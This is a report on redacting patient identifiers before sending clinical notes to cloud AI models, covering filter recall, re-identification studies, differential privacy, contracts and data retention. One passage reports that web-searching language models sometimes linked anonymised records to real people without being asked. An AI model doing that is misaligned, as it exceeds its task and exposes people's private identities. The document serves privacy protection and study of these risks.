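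Removing details can also improve one aspect of an answer while harming another. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite patients' questions to an online medical service as neutral clinical descriptions. The rewriting was meant to keep all the clinical content and remove only the patients' personal phrasing. Several leading models then listed possible diagnoses for both versions. The lists for the neutral versions were shorter and a larger share of their entries was plausible, but they included fewer of the most likely diagnoses and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss.

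That study tested wording, not redaction, but some filters use a local model to paraphrase a message before sending it, which could have the same effect. A shorter list of diagnoses is easier to read, but that would not be worth it for Lindqvist if the list left out malaria.

Medical exam questions would allow a larger and cheaper test. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* describes such a set-up.

The 2026 paper takes multiple-choice cases from the US medical licensing exam, uses one model to anonymise them, and tests whether another still picks the right diagnosis. The answer options may hide part of the loss in accuracy, though, because a model doesn't have to produce "malaria" unprompted if it is on the list. When Li and colleagues hid the options from GPT-4.1-mini, its accuracy on questions from the same collection fell by 22%, even though nothing had been removed from the cases.

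None of these studies had doctors compare a cloud model's answers to clinical questions before and after redaction. A hospital could run that comparison on a few dozen old cases, using a local model or one that its business associate agreement covers, so that it could legally give the model the original notes too.

A user can also repair a redacted message before sending it. *From Patient Burdens to User Agency* (2025) describes SafeShare, a prototype that shows patients the redacted version of their message and waits for their approval. With such a preview, Lindqvist's doctor could easily spot the missing city and dates, then add that the fever began a week after a trip to the Brazilian Amazon. That would restore the malaria clue without naming the city or giving an exact date.

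## What still identifies a patient after redaction

A filter that keeps the useful medical details can still expose the patient. It may miss an identifier, or it may remove every identifier on its list but leave a description that fits only one person.

### The chance that a note is clean

Suppose that a filter finds each identifier with probability *r*, its recall, and that finding one has no effect on finding the next. It then finds two identifiers with probability *r* × *r*, and all *n* identifiers in a note with probability *r*ⁿ. The chance that it leaves at least one in place is 1 − *r*ⁿ:

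| Recall | 8 identifiers, as in Lindqvist's note | 20 identifiers | 59 identifiers, the average in Burkin's discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 64% | 95% |
| 99% | 8% | 18% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 2% | 6% |

If each note contains 20 identifiers, a filter needs a recall of 99.95% to leave an identifier in only one note in a hundred. No tool in Burkin's comparison reached that level. Palacios and colleagues found that the people who write the answer keys also miss identifiers, so true recall may be lower than published recall.

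Missed identifiers tend to cluster. A program that fails to recognise "Lindqvist" as a name will probably fail each time the name appears, and an unfamiliar page layout can make it miss several identifiers at once. In 1,000 notes with 20 identifiers each, a program with 99% recall misses 200 identifiers. Those misses would affect about 182 notes if they fell at random, but only 40 if they fell five per note.

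The formula therefore tends to overstate how many notes contain a leak. But the notes that do contain one are riskier than the formula implies, because a patient is easier to trace from a note that still has their surname in five places, or a name next to an address, than from one with a single stray date.

### A missed year and a missed name

*Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to check the formula. It describes a program of the same name for Greek hospitals, which removes identifiers from notes on the user's own computer before a cloud model extracts data from them. In a test on 500 discharge notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written about invented patients, the program removed 96.6% of the 7,937 identifiers. With about 16 identifiers per note, the formula predicts that 42% of the notes would keep at least one, which matches the test result.

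The close match is partly luck. The last column here is not in the paper. It shows how many notes would be affected if the same number of misses fell at random:

| What Morpheus missed | Misses | Notes affected | Notes affected if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's name or address | 199 | 180 | 164 |
| Details linked to the patient | 72 | 52 | 67 |
| All | 271 | 210 | 209 |

The patient's details clustered, as expected. The hospital's details were spread more evenly than they would be by chance, because nearly all of them were in the letterhead and each note has only one letterhead. The two effects happened to cancel out.

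Most of the 72 patient-linked identifiers that Morpheus missed were minor. Fifty-five were partial dates, usually a month and year in the medical history, and 14 were parts of a home address. Only three were complete: two relatives' phone numbers and the surname of someone accompanying the patient, which was the feminine form of the patient's own surname. Morpheus left no patient's own full name, record number, phone number or date of birth in any note. After redaction, 42% of the notes still contained an identifier, about 10% contained one linked to the patient, and 0.6% contained a complete identifier linked to the patient.

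The identifiers a filter misses differ greatly in how much they reveal. Safe Harbor permits a year alone, so leaving one in isn't an error. Leaving in "February 2019" is an error, but that date fits a great many patients, while a relative's phone number identifies a particular family. Ford and colleagues make the same point about names, noting that a stray "James" would hardly identify anyone in Britain. A single recall figure counts all misses equally, so a hospital that tests a filter should count missed names, numbers and addresses separately from missed dates.

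Morpheus also scans the outgoing text a second time, with separate rules, and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. This scan caught both of the phone numbers left after redaction but none of the other 269 remaining identifiers. It looks for text with a fixed format, which hospital names, for example, don't have.

The results may overstate how well the program works. Invented notes in standard layouts are probably easier to redact than real ones, and the researcher who settled disagreements about the answer key had also helped to develop Morpheus.

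### Whose identifiers programs miss

An average recall also hides differences between patients. Zambare and colleagues trained several models on American discharge summaries with typical American names, addresses and phone numbers. They then replaced those details with ones typical of speakers of other languages, still written in English, and measured recall again. The table also includes a public tagger trained on the i2b2 notes, and Llama 3.3, which they gave instructions and an example instead of training:

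| Model | American | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99% | 87% | 84% | 97% | 87% | 97% |
| Public i2b2 tagger | 94% | 94% | 84% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% |

By the formula above, a drop in recall from 99% to 80% would raise the share of eight-identifier notes with at least one leak from 8% to 83%. This comparison is rough because the team measured recall word by word, but the difference is too large to result from the scoring method.

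Llama's recall hardly changed. However, about a quarter of what it removed from the American notes was not an identifier. It also took more than three hours to process 100 notes, while BERT took about a minute.

Zambare and colleagues found no consistent gap between men's and women's names. Most differences were below five percentage points, though a four-point gap would still matter by the same arithmetic. But they cite a 2023 study by Xiao and colleagues that found large differences by gender and race in most of the methods it tested.

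Training on more varied names largely solved the problem. After the team trained BERT and two related models on identifiers from all the groups, the models' recall for the five languages was at least 99.5%. When the team left one group out of the training and tested on it, recall was between 95% and almost 100%. These figures may be somewhat too high because the same software generated the names for training and testing. It has few names for some languages, so the models may already have seen many of the test names.

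The type of note also affects how many identifiers a model finds. Llama 8B, trained on Canadian referral letters, found 97% of the identifiers in other letters from the same set but only 85% in American discharge summaries. Qwen 7B fell from 90% to 64%, while BERT lost one percentage point.

Redaction is harder still in languages other than English. Ford and colleagues report that when researchers adapted the old deid program to other languages, it found at most 76% of identifiers, and at most 23% of what it marked was correct. Rorris and colleagues added Greek name rules and lists of Greek hospitals to Morpheus because English models miss Greek names and mistake ordinary Greek words for people. However, only one of their invented patients had a name that wasn't in Greek letters, so the test gives almost no evidence of how Morpheus would handle names in Latin letters, such as Maria Lindqvist.

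An uncommon name that leaks is also more likely to identify the patient, because fewer people share it. Patients from small minorities can therefore face a higher risk both of a leak and of being recognised from it.

### What the rest of the note gives away

Even a perfect filter leaves the medical history, and medical histories differ by neighbourhood, income and age. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much a model can learn from the remaining text. They used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone in New York. They trained BERT to predict six facts from the cleaned text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note.

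The predictions beat random guessing for all six, even after training on only 1,000 notes. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time, while the month was the hardest to predict. Sex and year are not secrets under Safe Harbor, which lets both stay. The borough is more interesting because the rule requires removing it. Jiang and colleagues measured those predictions with AUC, roughly the chance that a model gives a higher score for a borough to a patient who lives there than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%:

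| What the model could read | AUC for the borough |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis only | 58.6% |
| The note after Philter | 78.4% |
| The original note | 82.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from text that Safe Harbor allows. The diagnosis result supports this conclusion, but the effect is small. The 78.4% figure is harder to interpret because Philter misses some identifiers. A leftover clinic or street name would help the model a great deal, and the team didn't measure how much these leftovers contributed to the result.

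The team then tested whether the predictions could identify individuals. They narrowed a list of patients to those who matched the predictions and chose one at random. At best, this gave the right person 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. Assuming the most common value for every fact gave the right person at most 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000 attempts, so the model's best rate was 37 times higher. Someone using this method alone would have no way to tell which guesses were right.

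The attackers in this test had the unusual advantages of thousands of labeled notes to train on and a list certain to include the patient. Jiang and colleagues also apply the 0.34% to all 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. That doesn't follow, because many more people would fit each description in a list of that size.

In other respects the test understates the risk. BERT is very small by current standards. The random choice was also made without using the rest of the note, whereas anyone trying to identify Lindqvist would start with the words "harbour pilot".

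An earlier test re-identified patients at a much higher rate. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match redacted notes to the personal details of several thousand heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. They compared three redaction tools, Philter and two taggers. Even after the best of the three masked more than 20% of the text, the model matched 9% of the notes to the right patient.

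That 9% comes from notes the team chose because they were easy to identify. When they took the first note for each patient, their early model matched only 5%. They then selected notes with as many personal details as possible near the beginning and let the model read more of each one, which raised its accuracy in training to 90%. About half of the later matches among heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers, but not all of these were details that a filter may leave in. The paper's example relied on age, sex and city, and Safe Harbor requires removing the city, so that match was partly due to a missed identifier.

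### What other people already know

Someone who has heard about a patient has far more to go on than a stranger who has only the note. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) describes the matches mentioned earlier between hospital records and news stories. The state sold the records, which covered almost every hospital stay in 2011, to anyone for $50. The news stories were local reports about named people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents. A match counted only if exactly one record fitted, and a reporter confirmed the matches by contacting patients.

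The records were less protected than Safe Harbor requires. They included five-digit ZIP codes, the month of discharge and the patient's age in months. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, repeated the test in two other states and then removed further details to approximate Safe Harbor:

| State | Matched in the data as released | Matched after further removal |
|---|---|---|
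| Washington | 35 of 81 (43%) | Not tested |
| Maine | 69 of 244 (28%) | 8 of 244 (3%) |
| Vermont | 16 of 47 (34%) | 5 of 47 (11%) |

Safe Harbor reduces the share of patients who can be identified, but not to zero. The Maine figure may be slightly too high because the team left in the names of seven larger towns, which the rule doesn't allow. The team didn't contact patients in Maine or Vermont to check the matches. Vermont's 11% is only five people.

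People who appear in the news are not typical patients, but an employer, a neighbour or a bank often knows the same details a newspaper would report: where and why someone went to hospital, and roughly when. A match can then reveal much more than the accident, because some of the Washington records also listed drug and alcohol use or sexually transmitted diseases. The state has since divided its data into three levels of access, according to *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, the later version of Sweeney's study.

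This kind of matching used to take skill and patience, but language models that can search the web have made it much easier. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested models on a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. When given the least information, the models identified 79% of the people, compared with 56% for an older matching method. They also traced some redacted chatbot conversations to specific people. In a separate test, they sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked.

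Scientists are unusually easy to identify because their work is online. Details of a patient's illness are usually not online unless the case has been in the news or the patient has described it on a public forum.

Before sending redacted text, a hospital can estimate this risk by counting how many of its own patients fit the description. *PrivMeSA* (2026) applies this measure to a local medical model that consults remote ones. Another language model reads everything the local model sent out during a visit and extracts details such as age, vital signs and the main complaint. A program then counts the matching patients among 205,504 people who had visited an emergency department. *PrivMeSA* treats the patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer match, a threshold taken from a US government rule against publishing counts below 11. Because the count covers all the messages together, it also catches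 details that identify a patient only in combination.

### How likely anyone is to try

Few people are known to have re-identified patients outside research. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, mostly by researchers who wanted to show it could be done. None involved clinical text, and only one used data that met a recognised standard for de-identification. That attack had a success rate of 0.013%, or about one person in 7,700. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient identified from MIMIC-III, although researchers around the world have used it for years.

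This is reassuring but not conclusive. An employer who secretly looked up a job applicant would have no reason to publish the result. Yoo and colleagues point out that the agreements people sign to get hospital data often penalise re-identification, which gives anyone who finds a weakness a reason not to report it. Sweeney cites a 1996 survey in which a third of the 84 large companies that replied said they used employees' medical records in decisions such as hiring and firing. Those records presumably had names on them, so the survey shows why an employer might want to re-identify a patient, but not how it could. The review also predates the experiments with web-searching models.

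Ford and colleagues estimate the risk from missed identifiers by multiplying three probabilities: that the filter leaves an identifier in, that an attacker recognises it among the surrogates, and that the attacker gets access to the text at all. They conclude that the product is close to zero for the secure research environments common in Britain, and the third probability does much of the work. A cloud model falls somewhere between such an environment and open publication:

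| | Published data set | Secure research environment | One note sent to a provider under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | Approved researchers | The provider's systems and some of its staff |
| Other data they could compare it with | Anything | Only what the data's owner has approved | The web, and whatever else the provider holds |
| How long it remains available | Indefinitely | Until the owner withdraws access | Often about 30 days |
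| Patients in it | Thousands | Thousands | One |

A single note about Lindqvist's fever carries much less risk if a company keeps it for a month and has promised not to try to identify her than if it is in a public archive. The attack rates in this section mostly measure how often someone who tries to identify patients could succeed, and a provider has little to gain from trying.

The risk rises if someone steals the provider's logs, which may hold notes from many hospitals, or if a court orders the provider to hand them over. Redaction is most valuable in these cases because the contract no longer protects anyone.

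### The account behind the message

A chatbot provider may still know who sent a message after identifiers are removed from the text. A patient asking about her thyroid disease can leave out her name, birth date and city, but her account usually includes an email address or phone number, and a payment card if she subscribes. The provider also receives her IP address with every message. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule lists email and IP addresses as identifiers, but a filter that edits only the text doesn't remove them from the account or connection data.

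Earlier conversations also help identify a patient. If she asked about Graves' disease in January, flights to Manaus in February and a fever in March, her account links the three even if a filter cleaned each message. Connecting her medical record makes the filter almost irrelevant, because the record contains her name.

Redaction still protects people other than the account holder. If Lindqvist asks about a colleague's illness, the account doesn't reveal which colleague, although a question about "my mother" narrows the search to one person. Redaction also helps if someone sees the text without the account details, such as a staff member who reviews only a flagged message.

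A doctor's account names only the doctor, but it often reveals the hospital and the specialty too. The time of the request suggests when the patient was there. "A 47-year-old harbour pilot with a fever" might fit a few people in the country, but it fits only one of the patients whom a particular doctor at St Brannoc's saw that afternoon. If the hospital sends all staff requests through a single account, the provider can't tell which doctor asked, but it still knows the hospital and the time.

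### Differential privacy

All these tests depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and how hard the attacker will try. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that avoids such guesses. It applies to programs that add randomness to their output. Take two data sets, A and B, that are the same except for one patient's record. The program is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs,

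P(output from A) ≤ e^ε × P(output from B)

and the same holds with A and B swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the patient's record as without it, so the output reveals almost nothing about that person. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7 times. If it is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a promise at all.

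To apply this idea to text, a program can replace every word with a randomly chosen one, favouring words with similar meanings. A smaller ε means more randomness. Some versions also loosen the limit for words far apart in meaning, so someone who sees "dengue" in the output can't tell whether the original word was "malaria" but can probably tell it wasn't "Tuesday".

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested two such methods on 102 notes from intensive care patients. They used each method alone, and after a tagger or a language model had removed the identifiers. To see whether the text was still useful, they trained a model on the altered notes and tested it on originals. One task was to tell drugs from disorders. The other was to tell whether a drug had caused a disorder or a doctor had prescribed it as a treatment. These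 are the F1 scores, with the best result at any ε for the methods that add randomness:

| Training notes | Drugs or disorders | Cause or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redacted by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Redacted by a tagger | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Random replacement only | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Tagger, then random replacement | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Language model, then random replacement | 0.45 | 0.33 |

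With so few notes, differences of a few points mean little, so the redacted notes were probably no better than the originals for the first task. But random replacement clearly did damage. At the strongest privacy settings, it left too little usable text to train a model for the second task.

Only a language model followed by random replacement left less than 10% of the identifying text in place. GPT-4o, the best of the five language models at removing identifiers, missed 310 of 879 when used alone. One of the random methods, used alone at its weakest settings, left 76% of the identifying text in place. The Dutch list of identifiers included rare diseases and their treatments, which few other lists do, but a doctor asking about such a disease could hardly leave it out.

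The formal guarantee was also weak throughout. Miranda and colleagues tested values of ε from 8 to 1,024 and acknowledge that the theoretical protection fades above 10. Most of the scores in the table come from an ε of 512, where there is practically no formal guarantee and any protection has to come from the ordinary redaction done beforehand.

Differential privacy works much better for statistics than for questions about one patient. A hospital can publish the average length of stay for thousands of patients with a small ε, because no single patient affects the average much. Lindqvist's doctor, however, needs an answer that depends heavily on one patient's trip, fever and thyroid disease. If enough randomness were added to hide those facts, the cloud model would receive much the same text whoever the patient was.

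## Where the filter runs, and the alternatives to it

A filter protects a patient only from whoever handles the text after filtering. The filter has to read the patient's name and record number, so it matters whose machine it runs on. It can run on the user's device, on a gateway (a hospital server that forwards staff requests to the provider), or on the servers of a company that sells de-identification as a cloud service.

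| | Browser or phone | Hospital gateway | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the raw text | The user, and other software on the device | The hospital's server and its administrators | All of these, plus the company that runs the service |
| Hardware | A few gigabytes of memory for a small model | A server, usually with a graphics card | Nothing special |
| Who maintains it | The user, or the IT department on every machine | The IT department, in one place | The company |
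| Can it look up the patient's chart? | Seldom | Yes, if the hospital connects it | Only if the hospital sends the details too |

If the filter runs on a laptop, the raw text never crosses a network. But ward computers and phones rarely have the graphics card that the more accurate detectors need. A doctor in a hurry can also skip the filter and paste the note straight into a chatbot.

One gateway can serve the whole hospital, and staff need to enter its building names only once. Posada and colleagues ran TIDE 2.0 on a server with a single NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre graphics card, though they processed research notes in bulk rather than doctors' live questions. Local detectors vary widely in performance. *De-identification of Turkish Electronic Health Records Using Local Large Language Models* (Koçak, Ismayilov and Akçalı, 2026) compares 11 models on 221 Turkish documents and reports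 F1 scores from 0.56, for the medical model MedGemma, to 0.96.

A gateway can't normally read what a doctor types into ChatGPT's website, because the browser encrypts it for OpenAI. The hospital can offer its own chat page that sends every request through the gateway. Or it can install a certificate on its computers that lets the gateway decrypt the traffic, filter it and encrypt it again. Neither method filters what a doctor sends from a personal phone on a mobile network. A gateway also brings many patients' raw notes together on one machine, which makes that machine worth attacking.

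The cloud service must receive the identifiers in order to remove them. As Posada and colleagues point out, the hospital therefore needs a BAA with the service. If the same company offers a language model under the same agreement, the doctor could ask that model about the original note.

A cloud detector makes more sense when a contract covers the detector but not the next recipient of the text, as with the web searches that ASQ-PHI was designed for. OpenAI, for example, excludes live web search from its BAA.

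### A local design, step by step

Suppose that St Brannoc's builds its own filter, and Lindqvist's doctor pastes in the note and attaches a PDF of her blood tests. A sound program would do the following:

1. **Gather everything that will leave.** This includes the attachment and its name, since "Lindqvist_Maria_bloods.pdf" gives her away even if the PDF is clean. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists file names and metadata among the places where PHI turns up. The program should refuse any type of file it can't read.
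2. **Run the detectors, and block sending if one fails.** A detector that has crashed may return an empty list, which looks the same as a note with no identifiers. The program therefore needs a separate signal that the detector finished. Some software also cuts off text that is too long for the model, without any warning. One way to catch this is to add an invented name at the very end and block the message if the detector doesn't find it.
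3. **Replace the identifiers** and store the linking table locally.
4. **Check the output against known identifiers.** The program searches the altered text for every value in the linking table and every identifier in the patient's chart. If it finds "Lindqvist" or 4471902, it holds the message back. A match on "Graves" needs a person to look at it, because it may be the disease.
5. **Show the doctor the result** next to the original, including the text taken from the PDF, and wait for approval.
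6. **Send it, and keep the raw text out of the logs.** Developers often record a whole request when something goes wrong, and some programs send crash reports to an outside company. A log of the time, the number of identifiers of each type and whether the program blocked the message is usually enough to trace a fault.
7. **Repeat all of this for every follow-up message.** If the doctor adds "Her husband Erik has a fever too", the program must catch Erik's name and use the same linking table as before. If the model can request more of the chart, that text has to go through the filter as well.

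The fourth step can't catch an identifier that is in neither the table nor the chart, such as the name of a friend who travelled with her, so only the doctor's review might catch it.

### The Local PHI Scrubber and human review

*Local PHI Scrubber* (2026), a conference abstract from the American Medical Informatics Association, describes a small program of this kind, a free Chrome extension by Weatherhead, McCaffrey and Golovko, who also wrote the ASQ-PHI questions. A clinician pastes a note into the extension's window and clicks a button. The extension sends the text, with instructions based on Safe Harbor, to Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model on the same computer. The clinician must then review the original and altered versions side by side. Another click puts the altered text into the chat box of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The extension doesn't report usage data to its makers.

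The separate window is a good choice. If the doctor pasted the raw note into the provider's page to clean it there, the provider's software could read it before anyone pressed "send". According to OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), OpenAI's app or website may store unfinished messages on the user's device.

The choice of model is more doubtful. Phi-3 Mini rewrites the whole note, which it did poorly in Kuo and colleagues' test when given no worked examples. Using placeholders such as DATE would also remove Lindqvist's seven days unless the doctor typed them back in.

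Much therefore depends on the review, but the abstract doesn't report how many errors reviewers catch. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which clinicians, each working alone, marked identifiers in unfiltered notes. They found 81% of the identifiers on average in the study by Neamatullah and colleagues, and 98.6% in the study by Kuo and colleagues. If a filter leaves 80 identifiers in a thousand notes, a reviewer would miss about 15 of them at the lower rate and about one at the higher rate.

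Reviewing is a different task, so the true number could be outside that range. A leftover name stands out among placeholders, but people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. A doctor who has approved fifty clean notes will probably look less carefully at the next one. A hospital could measure this by leaving invented names in test notes and counting how many its staff catch.

### What the alternatives protect against

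Redaction is one of several ways to limit what a provider can learn or leak:

| Method | What the provider receives | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The note without the identifiers that the filter found | Exposure of names and numbers if the provider's copies leak | Missed identifiers, recognisable stories |
| BAA with little or no retention | The full note | Misuse by the provider, and later leaks of stored text | Exceptions to the deletion rules, breaches during processing |
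| Local answering model | Nothing | Anything that could happen at a provider | Breaches at the hospital, possibly weaker answers |
| Hardware-isolated computing | The full note, in memory that the provider's staff can't read | Curious staff and most intruders | Flaws in the chip or in the approved software |
| HERALD | Sentences with most of the important words encrypted | Readers of the medical content | Lost meaning, patterns in repeated words |

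### Contracts and retention

With a BAA, St Brannoc's may send Lindqvist's note unaltered, but the provider may still keep copies. These were the main terms at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026:

| Product | Can a BAA cover it? | How long the provider keeps prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API with Zero Data Retention | Yes | Not stored, if the customer uses only eligible features |
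| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Yes | For the whole contract, unless the user deletes them or the hospital sets a shorter period |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Business | No | Under the ordinary terms of the plan |
| Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API | Yes | 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models; other models by default store none |
| Anthropic's API with zero data retention | Yes | Not stored, but Fable and Mythos are normally unavailable |
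| Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | No | Under the ordinary terms of the plan |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are Anthropic's newest models in that group. A hospital that wants to use them on patient data has to accept that a copy is kept for 30 days, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes the retention as part of the company's safety work.

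OpenAI has tried to avoid that trade-off. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI's plan for Private Safety Processing, software that looks for signs of misuse across related requests. The customer's text stays on the customer's systems, or at OpenAI encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow warning signal. The software still has to read a note to check it, even if the company promises that no employee will see it.

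OpenAI may suspend zero retention over severe risks. After written notice, it may also replace zero retention for particular models with encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. Hospitals with a BAA may continue to use PHI under those terms.

Both companies make further exceptions. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated checks flag it, even under zero retention or a BAA. These checks could plausibly flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents. OpenAI may keep the results of its safety checks indefinitely, but not the text it checked.

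The two companies also differ in how they keep PHI out of features that a BAA doesn't cover. Anthropic's API blocks most uncovered features, such as running code, by returning an error when a HIPAA-ready customer requests them. But it accepts requests that use its browser tool, which is also uncovered. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the hospital has to turn off memory, web search and other unsupported functions, and OpenAI makes the hospital solely liable for a breach if it doesn't. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock needs a BAA with Amazon, because Anthropic's doesn't apply there.

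### When a court stopped deletion

Promises to delete data usually have an exception for legal duties, which affected a very large number of people in 2025. In May a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright case. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero retention. If Lindqvist had asked about her thyroid that June and deleted the conversation the same day, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

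The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect API customers who used zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored data from them to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had agreed to, allowed OpenAI to resume deleting new data. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the older data.

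The publishers also wanted to read users' conversations. OpenAI drew a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). On 5 January 2026, a district court upheld the order to hand them over in de-identified form (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Ten days later, the magistrate judge called the amount OpenAI had removed "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo the work and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, 2026). OpenAI therefore redacted the conversations long after users had written them, and a court decided how much it could remove.

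In March the same judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The copyright case was still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Answering with a local model

If the hospital runs the answering model itself, no cloud provider receives any data, and the doctor can keep Manaus, the dates and the job in the prompt. The hospital then needs more powerful hardware than it would for a filter, and staff to maintain it. The answers may also be worse than those of the best cloud models.

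That may not matter much for narrow tasks. At the same AMIA conference, Dukyong Yoon of Yonsei University presented a study in which three Gemini models ran behind a firewall and judged from 395 intensive care notes whether a feeding tube was in use. According to AMIA, one model's F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, rose from 0.57 to 0.73 with written rules for ambiguous wording. That is far from perfect, but the team got the improvement without sending any notes out. Explaining a traveller's fever is a broader task, and a weak model is a greater drawback for the doctor there.

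### Hardware-isolated computing

Ordinary encryption ends when the provider decrypts the request. Confidential computing keeps the text encrypted in the computer's memory too:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated area whose contents even the machine's administrators can't read.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The hospital's computer compares the fingerprint with that of a version it trusts. This check is called remote attestation.
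4. If they match, it encrypts the note so that only the isolated area can open it. The model answers there and encrypts its reply.

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger and easier-to-audit guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle incidents and software updates. Every update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to examine the new version before the hospital trusts it. The isolation doesn't help if the approved software itself writes the note to a log. The hospital also still needs a contract, because HHS treats a cloud company that stores encrypted PHI as a business associate even if the company has no key.

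### Encrypting selected words with HERALD

HERALD goes further than redaction and hides much of the medical content as well. Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, describe how the program prepares a text on the user's machine:

1. It converts the text to lower case and tidies the spacing.
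2. A medical tagger marks diagnoses, drugs, test results and identifiers. Grammar rules add other important nouns and numbers.
3. It reduces each marked word to its dictionary form, so "tumors" becomes "tumor".
4. It encrypts each marked word with a secret key and puts special marks around the result. The same word always gets the same code.

"Fever since 27 February" might become "[qR7w!] since [4k] [Zp0vTe2m]". The codes here are invented, and brackets stand in for HERALD's marks. The program decodes the reply on the user's machine.

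Sheth and colleagues tested the method on three public medical data sets, including multiple-choice questions, and report results close to those for unencrypted text. They attribute this partly to further training, in which a model can learn the codes as it would learn rare words. A cloud model used by Lindqvist's doctor would not have had that training, so it couldn't interpret "[qR7w!]" as fever or base a diagnosis on it. Some of the multiple-choice tests also left the answer options readable, which gives a model far more information than an open question would. HERALD therefore looks better suited to sorting large numbers of similar notes than to answering one doctor's question.

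The codes also leak a little information. Someone with many encrypted notes could guess that the most common codes stand for common words. In the paper's sample question, each encrypted word also has the same number of characters as the original, which reveals the original's length.

### A contract or a filter

The case for relying on a BAA is that the doctor can include every detail in the question. Many hospitals already trust outside companies with their entire record systems, so one more supplier under the same kind of contract may add little risk.

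The opposing argument is that data never sent cannot leak. A contract can provide for compensation after a breach, but it can't make stolen logs private again, and it doesn't bind a court. Terms can also change, as hospitals found when Anthropic's strongest models came with 30-day data retention.

But that argument fully supports only running the answering model locally. A filter still sends the cloud model any identifier it fails to recognise, and it would usually send Lindqvist's job too.

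A contract is the better choice when the answer depends on dates, places or a long history, and for scans and connected records that are hard to filter. Redaction is better when no contract covers the recipient, or when the question doesn't need the details. If the local newspaper has written about the patient, the story will still be recognizable without the name, so the hospital would do better to use its own model.

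A hospital with a BAA can also redact lightly. The contract permits it to send PHI, so its filter doesn't have to satisfy Safe Harbor and need only remove identifiers with no medical use, such as names, record numbers and addresses. The filter can leave in the dates and the mention of Manaus. If the provider's logs leak, the note in them won't have the patient's name, and if the filter misses an identifier, the contract still applies.

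### Hospital data in research

PhysioNet distributes the MIMIC hospital records to researchers. The records are de-identified, but PhysioNet says everyone who gets access must also promise not to share them with anyone else. Sending the records to a cloud model's API counts as sharing.

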